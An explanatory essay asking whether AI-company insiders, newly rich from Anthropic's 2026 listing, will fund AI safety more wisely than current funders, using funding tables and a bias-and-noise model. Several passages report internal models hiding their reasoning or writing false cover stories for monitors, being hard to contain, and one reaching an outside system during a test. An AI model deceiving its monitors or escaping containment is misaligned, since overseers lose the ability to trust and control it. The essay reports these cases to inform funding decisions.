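# Will donors enriched by AI companies be better or worse informed than current AI safety funders?

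## Who are the new donors, and who funds AI safety now?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It includes technical research on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, testing what those systems can do, and policy work on how governments should regulate the companies that build them. Those companies do much of the technical work themselves. Independent research groups and advocacy organisations rely largely on donations, and up to 2026 most of that money came from a few funders, mainly Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

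The new donors are founders and employees of AI companies whose shares have become extremely valuable. Many have promised to give away a large part of their shares, and some of that money will probably go to AI safety. Here, "insider donor" means anyone whose donations come from equity in an AI company they founded, work at or used to work at.

Their arrival matters to independent funders, meaning donors or foundations that neither work for an AI company nor have a significant stake in one. An independent funder could support a safety project this year or save the money. One argument for saving it is that the coming donors have seen the technology from inside and will know better than today's funders which projects deserve support, so the choice should be left to them. The argument fails if they don't know more, or if what they know doesn't help them choose.

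How much money is coming is a separate question. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money will reach the same charities next year, a dollar is worth more to them now. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts the discussion that followed. Kaufman's point favours giving early, whether the new donors are wise or foolish, while the premise about information favours waiting.

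### The new money

The largest promises from individuals come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Most of what Anthropic and its people have promised to give is stock, so the value of the promises moves with the share price, which swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. The offer price of $83 is the steadiest basis for estimating that value.

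Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity. At the offer price, the pledges are worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press figure in Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In January, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, quoted estimates of $3.7 billion for each founder's fortune, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. By late October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, was using a much higher private share price. The founders have therefore had less than a year to get used to giving on anything like the present scale.

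The pledges are not binding. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists its shares, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders could also give away nearly all their shares without losing control of the company. The filing describes a special share, held by a company the co-founders own together, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Sataua explains that a founder can keep a say over that share while holding only 2% of the ordinary stock they had at the listing. A separate trust, however, picks a majority of the board.

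The new donors also include Anthropic's staff. About half of its roughly 5,300 employees take part in a programme under which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds more. According to Canelakes's summary of the plan documents filed with the S-1, Anthropic adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every one pledged by newer arrivals. An early employee who pledges 100 shares therefore sends 400 to charity, and a recent hire sends 200.

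No official total for these pledges is public. Estimates by the news site TechCrunch come to about $20 billion of pledged stock and $46 billion of matching stock at the offer price, an average match of roughly 2.3 to 1. If the estimate is right, about two thirds of the pledged stock is matched at the three-for-one rate, so most of the employees' charitable money belongs to people who joined early. They have worked with the technology inside the company the longest, and presumably they also have the most wealth invested in the company.

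Anthropic pays its side of the match in non-voting stock, and other shareholders bear the cost, which Weinberg discusses in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The programme cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses, according to S-1 figures cited in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

Holders can sell or give away little of this stock yet. Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period in which existing holders may not sell. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before that spring. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though part of their holding may be released after about 180 days.

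However, some insider donors already have cash, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, also reports that each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the listing. This report comes from a small news site and deserves some caution, but if it is correct, the founders could start giving at a scale that matters to AI safety at any time.

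Even after spring, shares that employees give away may take years to reach a working charity, because many will pass through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts in stock or cash, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends recipients later. The donor cannot take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for distributing it. (A private foundation, by contrast, must by US law spend about 5% of its assets a year.) Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that people in AI will give faster than earlier generations did, though he has a business interest in saying so. The historian of philanthropy Benjamin Soskis also expects more urgency this time, but notes that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe".

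### Company and foundation money

Anthropic has also set aside its own stock for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026. The company has already contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, according to the S-1. They are worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Each time the share price reaches a new milestone, the board may add up to 2% of the company, but it doesn't have to. The first milestone is 50% above the offer price, and each later one is 50% above the last. According to Token Runner, a milestone counts as reached only if the stock has closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and its average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued is also above it.

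A fund's legal form affects what it can pay for. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only a little and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" group, which may lobby freely and take some part in elections, but gifts to it are not deductible. Most AI safety research groups are charities. Groups that press for legislation often need to be a 501(c)(4) or have a sister organisation that is one. Because a donor-advised fund is part of a charity, money in one can pay for research but not, in practice, for a lobbying campaign.

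The Public Benefit Fund is a limited company wholly owned by Anthropic, which says it chose this form for flexibility between different kinds of giving (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Anthropic has promised that none of the equity in the fund will go to lobbying or political giving. It pays for those separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them. The board decides what the fund pays out and to whom until it approves a governance structure for the fund, and there is no timetable.

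It is also unclear whether much of the fund will go to AI safety. Anthropic says it does safety research inside the company because the research has commercial as well as public value. Its examples of uses for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to specific populations, most prominently workers who lose out to AI.

The other very large holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation's shares and share rights in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year. The foundation lists three initial programmes, including one for life sciences and one called AI Resilience, which supports "practical technical solutions"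 for getting the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs AI Resilience, which covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models.

Different people control these sums, so it would be misleading to add them together and call the total insider money. The founders' and employees' pledges are personal gifts. The match is company money, given when an employee donates. Anthropic's board controls the Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation has its own directors and staff. The premise that the new donors are well informed fits the personal gifts best, because the person who has seen the technology can also be the one who picks the grant. How well informed the two institutions are will depend on their grantmakers, and neither has many yet.

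It is also unclear how much of the personal money will go to AI safety. There is some reason to expect a fair amount, because several of Anthropic's early people have links to effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to do the most good per dollar and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But effective altruists also give a great deal of money to malaria nets and animal welfare, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the founders' pledge mainly as an answer to concentrated wealth. The gifts made public so far have mostly gone to other causes too. The company has promised $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $150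 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $200 million for work on AI and jobs. These are corporate gifts, and small compared with the pledges, so they are weak evidence about what individuals will choose.

### Who pays for AI safety now

The best public count of current funders is a running bulletin now hosted by Manifund, an online grants platform. It covers only each funder's AI safety grants and the staff who work on them. All the figures for 2026 and some for 2025 are estimates.

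| Funder | Moved in 2025 | Expected in 2026 (estimate) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
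| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Four smaller funders together | about $7 million | about $33 million | 6 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, developed as a way for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna to give away their fortune. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and AI safety is only one of its causes. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so current funders can have ties to AI companies too. Longview Philanthropy mainly finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors, and it also runs some funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through an elaborate process in which several evaluators score each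 applicant.

The 2025 column totals about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 54%. Without the OpenAI Foundation, a newcomer, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%. An earlier edition, the *ai safety funder bulletin* on the forum LessWrong, had already reported that Coefficient was more than doubling its giving in a year and Macroscopic more than tripling.

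These percentages are rough because the table counts some money twice. Coefficient has given to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. The bulletin's compilers do not think this changes the overall picture. If anything, it hides some of the concentration, since a dollar that passes from Coefficient through a second funder is counted under both. Lightcone Commons, for instance, is new to the table, but its first money came partly from Tallinn and Moskovitz. However, the table has no 2025 figure for Astralis and leaves out governments and most individual donors, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending outside the companies is lower than its share of the table's total.

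Still, no plausible correction would give the field many independent sources of money. A project that Coefficient declines can turn to a few other funders, all of them much smaller. If Coefficient's staff underrate a line of research, it may go without serious money for years, and nobody will see the results that would have shown the mistake. In October 2025, under its old name, Coefficient published an appeal for more funders in which it admitted to holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, credits it for its candour.

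The new pledges are very large for a field of this size. At the offer price, one per cent of what Anthropic's founders have pledged is $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. A few dozen insider donors with a serious interest in AI safety could end Coefficient's dominance by giving only a small fraction of their wealth.

It is less certain that the new donors would also end Coefficient's dominance over decisions. Since changing its name, Coefficient has presented itself as an adviser to other donors as well as a funder, and it invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to join one of its funds. Joining one is a natural choice for a newly wealthy engineer with a demanding job and no grantmaking experience. Longview and Astralis offer similar help. A donor from an AI company who accepts such help brings new money to the field, but the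 grants will mostly reflect what current funders believe, unless the donor's inside knowledge somehow reaches the people who choose the grants.

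## What does it mean for a donor to be better informed?

New donors who give in 2028 might be better informed than current funders who give in 2026, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Everyone will have learned more by 2028, and the new donors have also seen things inside the AI companies that current funders have not.

"Exogenous learning" is learning that happens whether or not a particular donor gives. The *Investing to give report* by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, treats it as the main source of the most important, and most uncertain, argument for giving later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a related effect he calls nearsightedness, in which it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful, so some of it is better left until later. But a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and an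 independent funder who kept the money will both have learned from the same two years, so this argument for waiting, however strong, is no reason to leave the choice to an Anthropic engineer.

An insider's information advantage can be short-lived. If an insider learns a fact in January and the company publishes it in April, the insider has an advantage only on decisions made in between.

### Four kinds of knowledge

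A good grant depends on at least four kinds of knowledge, and a donor can be strong in one and weak in the rest.

The most obvious kind of useful knowledge is what AI systems can do now and will soon be able to do. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists among its successes a grant to Percy Liang at Stanford for Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills that evaluators now run on leading models before release. A test like this is worth paying for only if its difficulty suits the models of the next year or two, because nobody learns much about the risk if every model passes or every model fails. Someone who has used a company's unreleased models has an advantage in judging the right difficulty.

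Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI capabilities were raising the value of technical safety work, and that by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". The much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some of the grants that Coefficient was slow to make. This is decent evidence that knowledge of AI capabilities matters, but weaker evidence that inside knowledge would have helped, because Coefficient describes a failure to act on a view rather than a lack of access to facts.

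A donor also needs to know which problems matter most. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient has made a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which designs safety measures meant to work even if an AI model is trying to get round them. The value of that work depends on how likely models are to turn against their developers, and on whether this will happen while people can still contain them. Two engineers who have used the same internal model could disagree about both. Some questions of priority also depend on ethics, such as whether to fund work on the welfare of AI systems, as Macroscopic does.

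A donor can also be better informed about the people and organisations who would do the work. In May 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient published a recruitment post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which describes how the team creates projects that nobody has applied to run. The staff identify a gap, headhunt a founder and help the founder get started. One project on their list is a credible public scorecard of AI companies. Even if everyone agreed that the scorecard was a good idea, the grant could fail because the founder was a poor manager or journalists didn't trust the scores.

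Current funders have private information of this kind. The post mentions hundreds of AI grants since 2015, a decade of watching what became of them, and "special funder access to private information about grantees". The claim about access is plausible because organisations tell their main funder things they don't publish, though anyone writing a recruitment post has a reason to talk up the employer. In the comments, a Coefficient grantmaker says specific information makes them doubt some grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest batch.

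Finally, a donor needs to know how politicians and the public will react to a grant. A grant to a conservative think tank working on AI policy is one example. Coefficient Giving says that some groups like this might do influential work but may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders. The same grant can therefore help or embarrass the think tank depending on who makes it, so a donor whose fortune comes from Anthropic also has to consider how the source of their money will look.

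Experienced funders find this kind of judgement hard. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, evaluators recommended some grants that the organisation running the process declined to pass on. That organisation says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, it also asked a panel of nine outside organisations to rate 30 to 35 proposed grants as positive or negative, or to abstain.

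Working at an AI company should help a donor a lot in understanding AI capabilities and somewhat in setting priorities. It should help them judge people mainly when the candidates are former colleagues, and there is no particular reason to expect it to help them understand politics.

### Bias and noise

Someone can know more and still judge worse. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose each grant has a true value v, meaning the good it would do per dollar, measured in points on some scale. A donor's estimate of it is

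estimate = v + b + e

where b is the donor's bias, an error that leans the same way each time, and e is noise, an error that varies at random around zero with a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster together away from the bull's-eye, and anyone watching can predict roughly where the next one will land. Noise is scatter, which allows no such prediction.

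The donor's error is b + e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². Over many grants, 2be averages to zero because e does, and e² averages to s², so the expected squared error is b² + s². The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that this equation is "completely trivial" yet extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He suspected that noise is often the larger problem. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but they actually differed by about 55%.

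The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured bias or noise for AI safety donors. An outsider with no bias but a lot of noise (b = 0, s = 4) has an expected squared error of 16. An insider might have half the noise (s = 2) because they understand the technology better. If the insider's bias is 3, their error is 9 + 4 = 13, and they are the better judge. If their bias is 4, their error is 16 + 4 = 20, and the outsider is better. The two are equal when the insider's bias is about 3.5.

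Noise is much easier to measure than bias. Without knowing the right answer, a funder can ask several grantmakers to assess the same application separately and compare their answers, which Kahneman calls a noise audit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's scoring process already collects most of the data for one. Measuring bias requires knowing the true value of the grant, and for much AI safety work nobody finds that out for years, if ever. This matters especially for insiders. If a group of Anthropic employees independently reach similar views about a set of grants, that is evidence of low noise, but they would agree just as closely if they all shared a large bias.

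### Pooling many donors

No single donor will decide where the money goes, so it is more relevant to compare groups. Suppose 16 donors estimate a grant's value separately and its funding follows their average. If their noise is independent, averaging divides s² by 16. The outsiders' error falls from 16 to 1. The insiders' noise term falls from 4 to 0.25, but averaging doesn't reduce their shared bias of 3, which adds 9, so their error is 9.25. Even with only two donors in each group, the outsiders' error is lower, at 8 compared with 11.

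This is unfair to insiders in one respect, because outsiders' errors aren't independent either. Outsiders read the same papers, talk to the same experts and often follow the same large funder. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If every pair of judgements in a group of n has correlation γ, the group averages out noise only as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten independent judges, and at 0.5, sixteen people count as fewer than two.

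The table shows how this affects the example. The last column is calculated by giving the two groups' averages equal weight and assuming that the outsiders' noise is unrelated to the insiders'.

| Expected squared error | Outsiders (b = 0, s = 4) | Insiders (b = 3, s = 2) | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor of each kind | 16 | 13 | 7.25 |
| 16 of each, independent noise | 1 | 9.25 | 2.56 |
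| 16 of each, noise correlated at 0.5 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 4.9 |

When the outsiders' errors are correlated, a mix of insiders and outsiders judges more accurately than either group alone, because the insiders make different errors. Adding insiders would reduce accuracy if the outsiders really were 16 independent judges.

AI safety funding in 2026 looks more like the correlated case. If each current funder made one independent judgement, weighted by its share of the money, then on the bulletin's figures the funders of 2025 would average out noise about as well as 1.9 equal funders. The funders of 2026, leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, would do about as well as 2.4. These estimates are rough. Coefficient has a large staff, whose discussions presumably remove some noise from its judgement. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, where twelve part-time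 recommenders advise on the grants, so judgement is somewhat less concentrated than money. But Coefficient also advises more than 20 individual donors, which pulls their judgements closer to its own.

The mix helps only if insiders use their own judgement rather than adopt Coefficient's. It is also optimistic to assume that donors' estimates will be averaged. When one rich donor can fund a project alone, whether it gets funded depends on the most enthusiastic donor's estimate.

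The oldest result about pooled judgement, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, has the same weakness. It assumes that each voter on a yes-or-no question has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

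Voters can fail to be independent even when they vote in secret and never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they still share evidence, concepts and methods, and whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. In a more realistic version of the theorem, a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share ("the group cannot beat the facts"). According to *Odds Law*, shared influences only slow the group's improvement if they never push the voters below even odds of being right. If they sometimes make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right, some error remains however large the group is.

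A company's staff are exposed to this problem because they use the same internal models, hear the same explanations from their managers and work with people who chose the same employer. Agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than agreement among ten. But current funders are exposed to it too. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a study of voting among people who influence each other, recounts an earlier result that a single highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. In AI safety, the obvious candidate is Coefficient.

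Hong and Page (2004) made a more famous argument for mixing in different people, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated problem solvers searching for high values among 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a value between 0 and 100. Each solver had its own rule for choosing which points to check, and when one got stuck, the next took over. Averaged over 50 trials, ten solvers chosen at random reached 94.5, while the ten best individual performers reached 92.6. The best performers used similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

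The Hong-Page result doesn't support the conclusion that adding insiders, or anyone else who thinks differently, will improve grantmaking. In one representative run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing the most able solvers could add little. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to derive an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". The arithmetic of correlated errors is a safer basis for the argument, and it implies that a newcomer who thinks differently helps only if their own errors aren't too large.

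### Bias that differs between kinds of work

So far the model has scored donors on how accurately they estimate a single grant. But a donor with a fixed budget for AI safety mostly needs to put grants in the right order, and a bias that is the same for every grant doesn't affect the order at all. If three grants are worth 10, 8 and 6, a donor who overrates everything by 3 sees 13, 11 and 9 and still funds the best one first. (The bias would still matter when the donor decides how much to give to AI safety and how much to malaria nets.)

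Bias does damage when it favours one kind of work over another. Suppose an advocacy group's proposal is worth 10 and an interpretability project, which studies what goes on inside AI models, is worth 8. A donor who overrates interpretability by 3 and judges advocacy correctly will value the interpretability project at 11 and wrongly rank it first.

In the model, when a donor compares two grants, the error in the estimated gap is the difference between the two biases plus the difference between the two noise terms. If the noise is independent, the expected squared error is (b₁ − b₂)² + 2s². This is 32 for the outsider in the example. For an insider comparing two grants of the same kind, the biases cancel and the expected squared error is 8. If the insider has a bias of 3 towards one kind of work and none towards another, it is 17 for a comparison between a grant of each kind.

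A single insider with these numbers is therefore better than a single outsider at both tasks. In groups of 16 with independent noise, insiders still do better when comparing projects of the same kind (0.5 against 2), but much worse when comparing projects of different kinds (9.5 against 2). The same people could be the best available judges of which hacking test to fund, but poor judges of whether the next ten million dollars should go to tests or to lobbying. Their noise will also vary by subject, since knowing an internal model well does little to help them predict how a senator will vote.

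Medical research shows a similar pattern. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding reviewers whose work is closely related to the applicant's would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. Quality here means later citations, which is an imperfect measure, but AI safety has no agreed measure.

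An earlier draft of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) formally models both expertise and bias. A reviewer can judge the quality of related applications more accurately, but also benefits privately whenever one of them wins funding. The reviewer advises a committee, which knows about the bias and makes the decision. If the private benefit is small, the committee follows the advice and gains from the reviewer's expertise. Above a certain threshold, the committee can no longer learn anything from the recommendation and rejects the application. An insider donor giving personal money has no such committee, so a large bias would directly affect the grants.

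## What do people inside AI companies know before outsiders do?

Insiders can judge grants less noisily than outsiders only if, when they donate, they know relevant things that outsiders don't yet know. The case that insiders learn such things before outsiders do became much stronger during 2026.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

An internal model is one that a company has built and uses itself but has not released. Leading AI companies nearly always have some, at least because they test models before selling them. By late 2026, internal models were far ahead of public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

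*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring it.

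For a donor to AI safety, the models' behaviour matters more than the theorems. Anyone can read about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an engineer who has watched a model give a false account of its own reasoning has a strong reason to fund work on monitoring, while outsiders have only anonymous quotations as evidence. The article is imperfect evidence, because people who talk to journalists about their employer may be more worried than their colleagues, and it doesn't give a number for "many". But neither company denied having much stronger models in-house, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

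The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models had been visible since the spring. On 7 April 2026 the company published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, whose public release it had decided to hold back because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Dario Amodei later listed the delay among safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, in a reply to a critic reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). By mid-July the company's most capable model was another internal one, which Anthropic calls Model 2 in its August *Risk Report* (2026). It was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

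Outsiders could read about these models, but that is a poor substitute for using them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model did very well, but METR (2026) also saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. Staff who work with an internal model every day make hundreds of observations like these, which reveal a lot about what the model can be trusted with and don't show up in a benchmark score.

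### How long the lead lasts

For Anthropic, several documents give the dates of both the evidence and its publication, and the gap between them shows how long only insiders had the evidence.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. Its evidence ran mainly to 20 August 2025, and it came out ten weeks later, on 28 October. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July and came out a month later, on 14 August. Those dates come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report's cybersecurity content. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers the four weeks to 16 March and came out about nine weeks later, on 19 May.

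The longest gap among these examples concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Outsiders learned this on 5 November, twelve weeks after the public report.

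In the documented cases, insiders therefore knew things about four to twelve weeks before outsiders. This weakens the argument that independent funders should hold their money back for better-informed donors. An independent funder who wants to know what Anthropic's staff knew in August can learn much of it by November and still make the decision themselves. That might justify delaying a grant by about three months, but not until insiders have their money.

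The lead also matters only if it lasts until insiders give. The lock-up on most employees' shares runs until about 26 weeks after the listing, more than twice the longest gap above, so most of what a donor knew on the day of the listing will be public by then. Donors who still work at the company will have a new lead, because they will have learned new things in the meantime. A former employee who recommends grants from a donor-advised fund in 2029 will still have an insider's experience and contacts, but the specific facts they know will be years old.

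Even if insiders' lead over outsiders stays the same number of weeks, it covers more progress when models improve faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. At that rate, models improve as much in twelve weeks as they used to in 23.

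Companies also never publish some of what they know. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential material that might help rival developers move faster, and that reason won't lapse after twelve weeks. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders lack most of the evidence behind them. Without it, they can't easily tell how far to trust the conclusions or how to apply them to a question METR didn't ask.

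### Does the private evidence change anyone's mind?

METR's staff know the public evidence well and sometimes see private evidence too, so their reviews come close to a natural experiment on how much difference the private evidence makes.

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked from the company's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

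This is good evidence for the insiders' case. A funder who relied on the public report would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring, and so might have underrated outside work on better monitoring. Some of Anthropic's staff could presumably have avoided this mistake. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave its technical employees broadly, as well as METR, access to all the text it had redacted for the public (Anthropic, 2025). If it did the same in 2026, many potential donors could have seen the examples that changed METR's mind.

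But while the private evidence changed one part of their judgement, Jurkovic and colleagues still concluded that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and seeing more of the evidence didn't resolve this criticism of its methods.

In other cases, private evidence has changed conclusions less. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, its own results suggested the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and the little extra information Anthropic gave it supported the same conclusion. In its study of the four companies that spring, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. In both cases, a careful outsider who read the published reports would have reached conclusions close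 to METR's.

The November assessment shows how much uncertainty can remain even with very good access. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, a difference that could plausibly be interpreted in two ways. METR said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

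In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both had seen the private data, which narrowed their disagreement to this point but didn't resolve it.

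### What insiders don't see, and what they can't pass on

People inside an AI company know very different things. An engineer who trains models may have little idea what the security team has found, and a recruiter or lawyer with a large shareholding may know nothing about training or security. In the spring of 2026, when much of the AI safety world was planning around an Anthropic listing, an employee pointed out in an online discussion that only a few people on the finance team could know whether it would happen. Thousands of people who stood to become rich from the listing had to guess, as outsiders did.

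Some facts are unknown to everyone at the company. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a security test, because a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents, which it announced on 30 July. It found the January case only in August, while assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside evaluator, and published it on 9 September. The company therefore went about seven months without knowing about the case, and outsiders learned of it within six weeks of the company. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, which suggests how little of its models' behaviour any one employee can have seen.

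Insiders also see mainly their own company. An Anthropic engineer has no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's internal models, but a donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI in general needs to know about both. METR has had access to four companies, so in this respect it is better informed than most employees of any of them. It may soon know more about Anthropic, because in September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a check on it, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. This is a serious objection to METR as a watchdog, but social ties are also one of the ways information gets out of AI companies.

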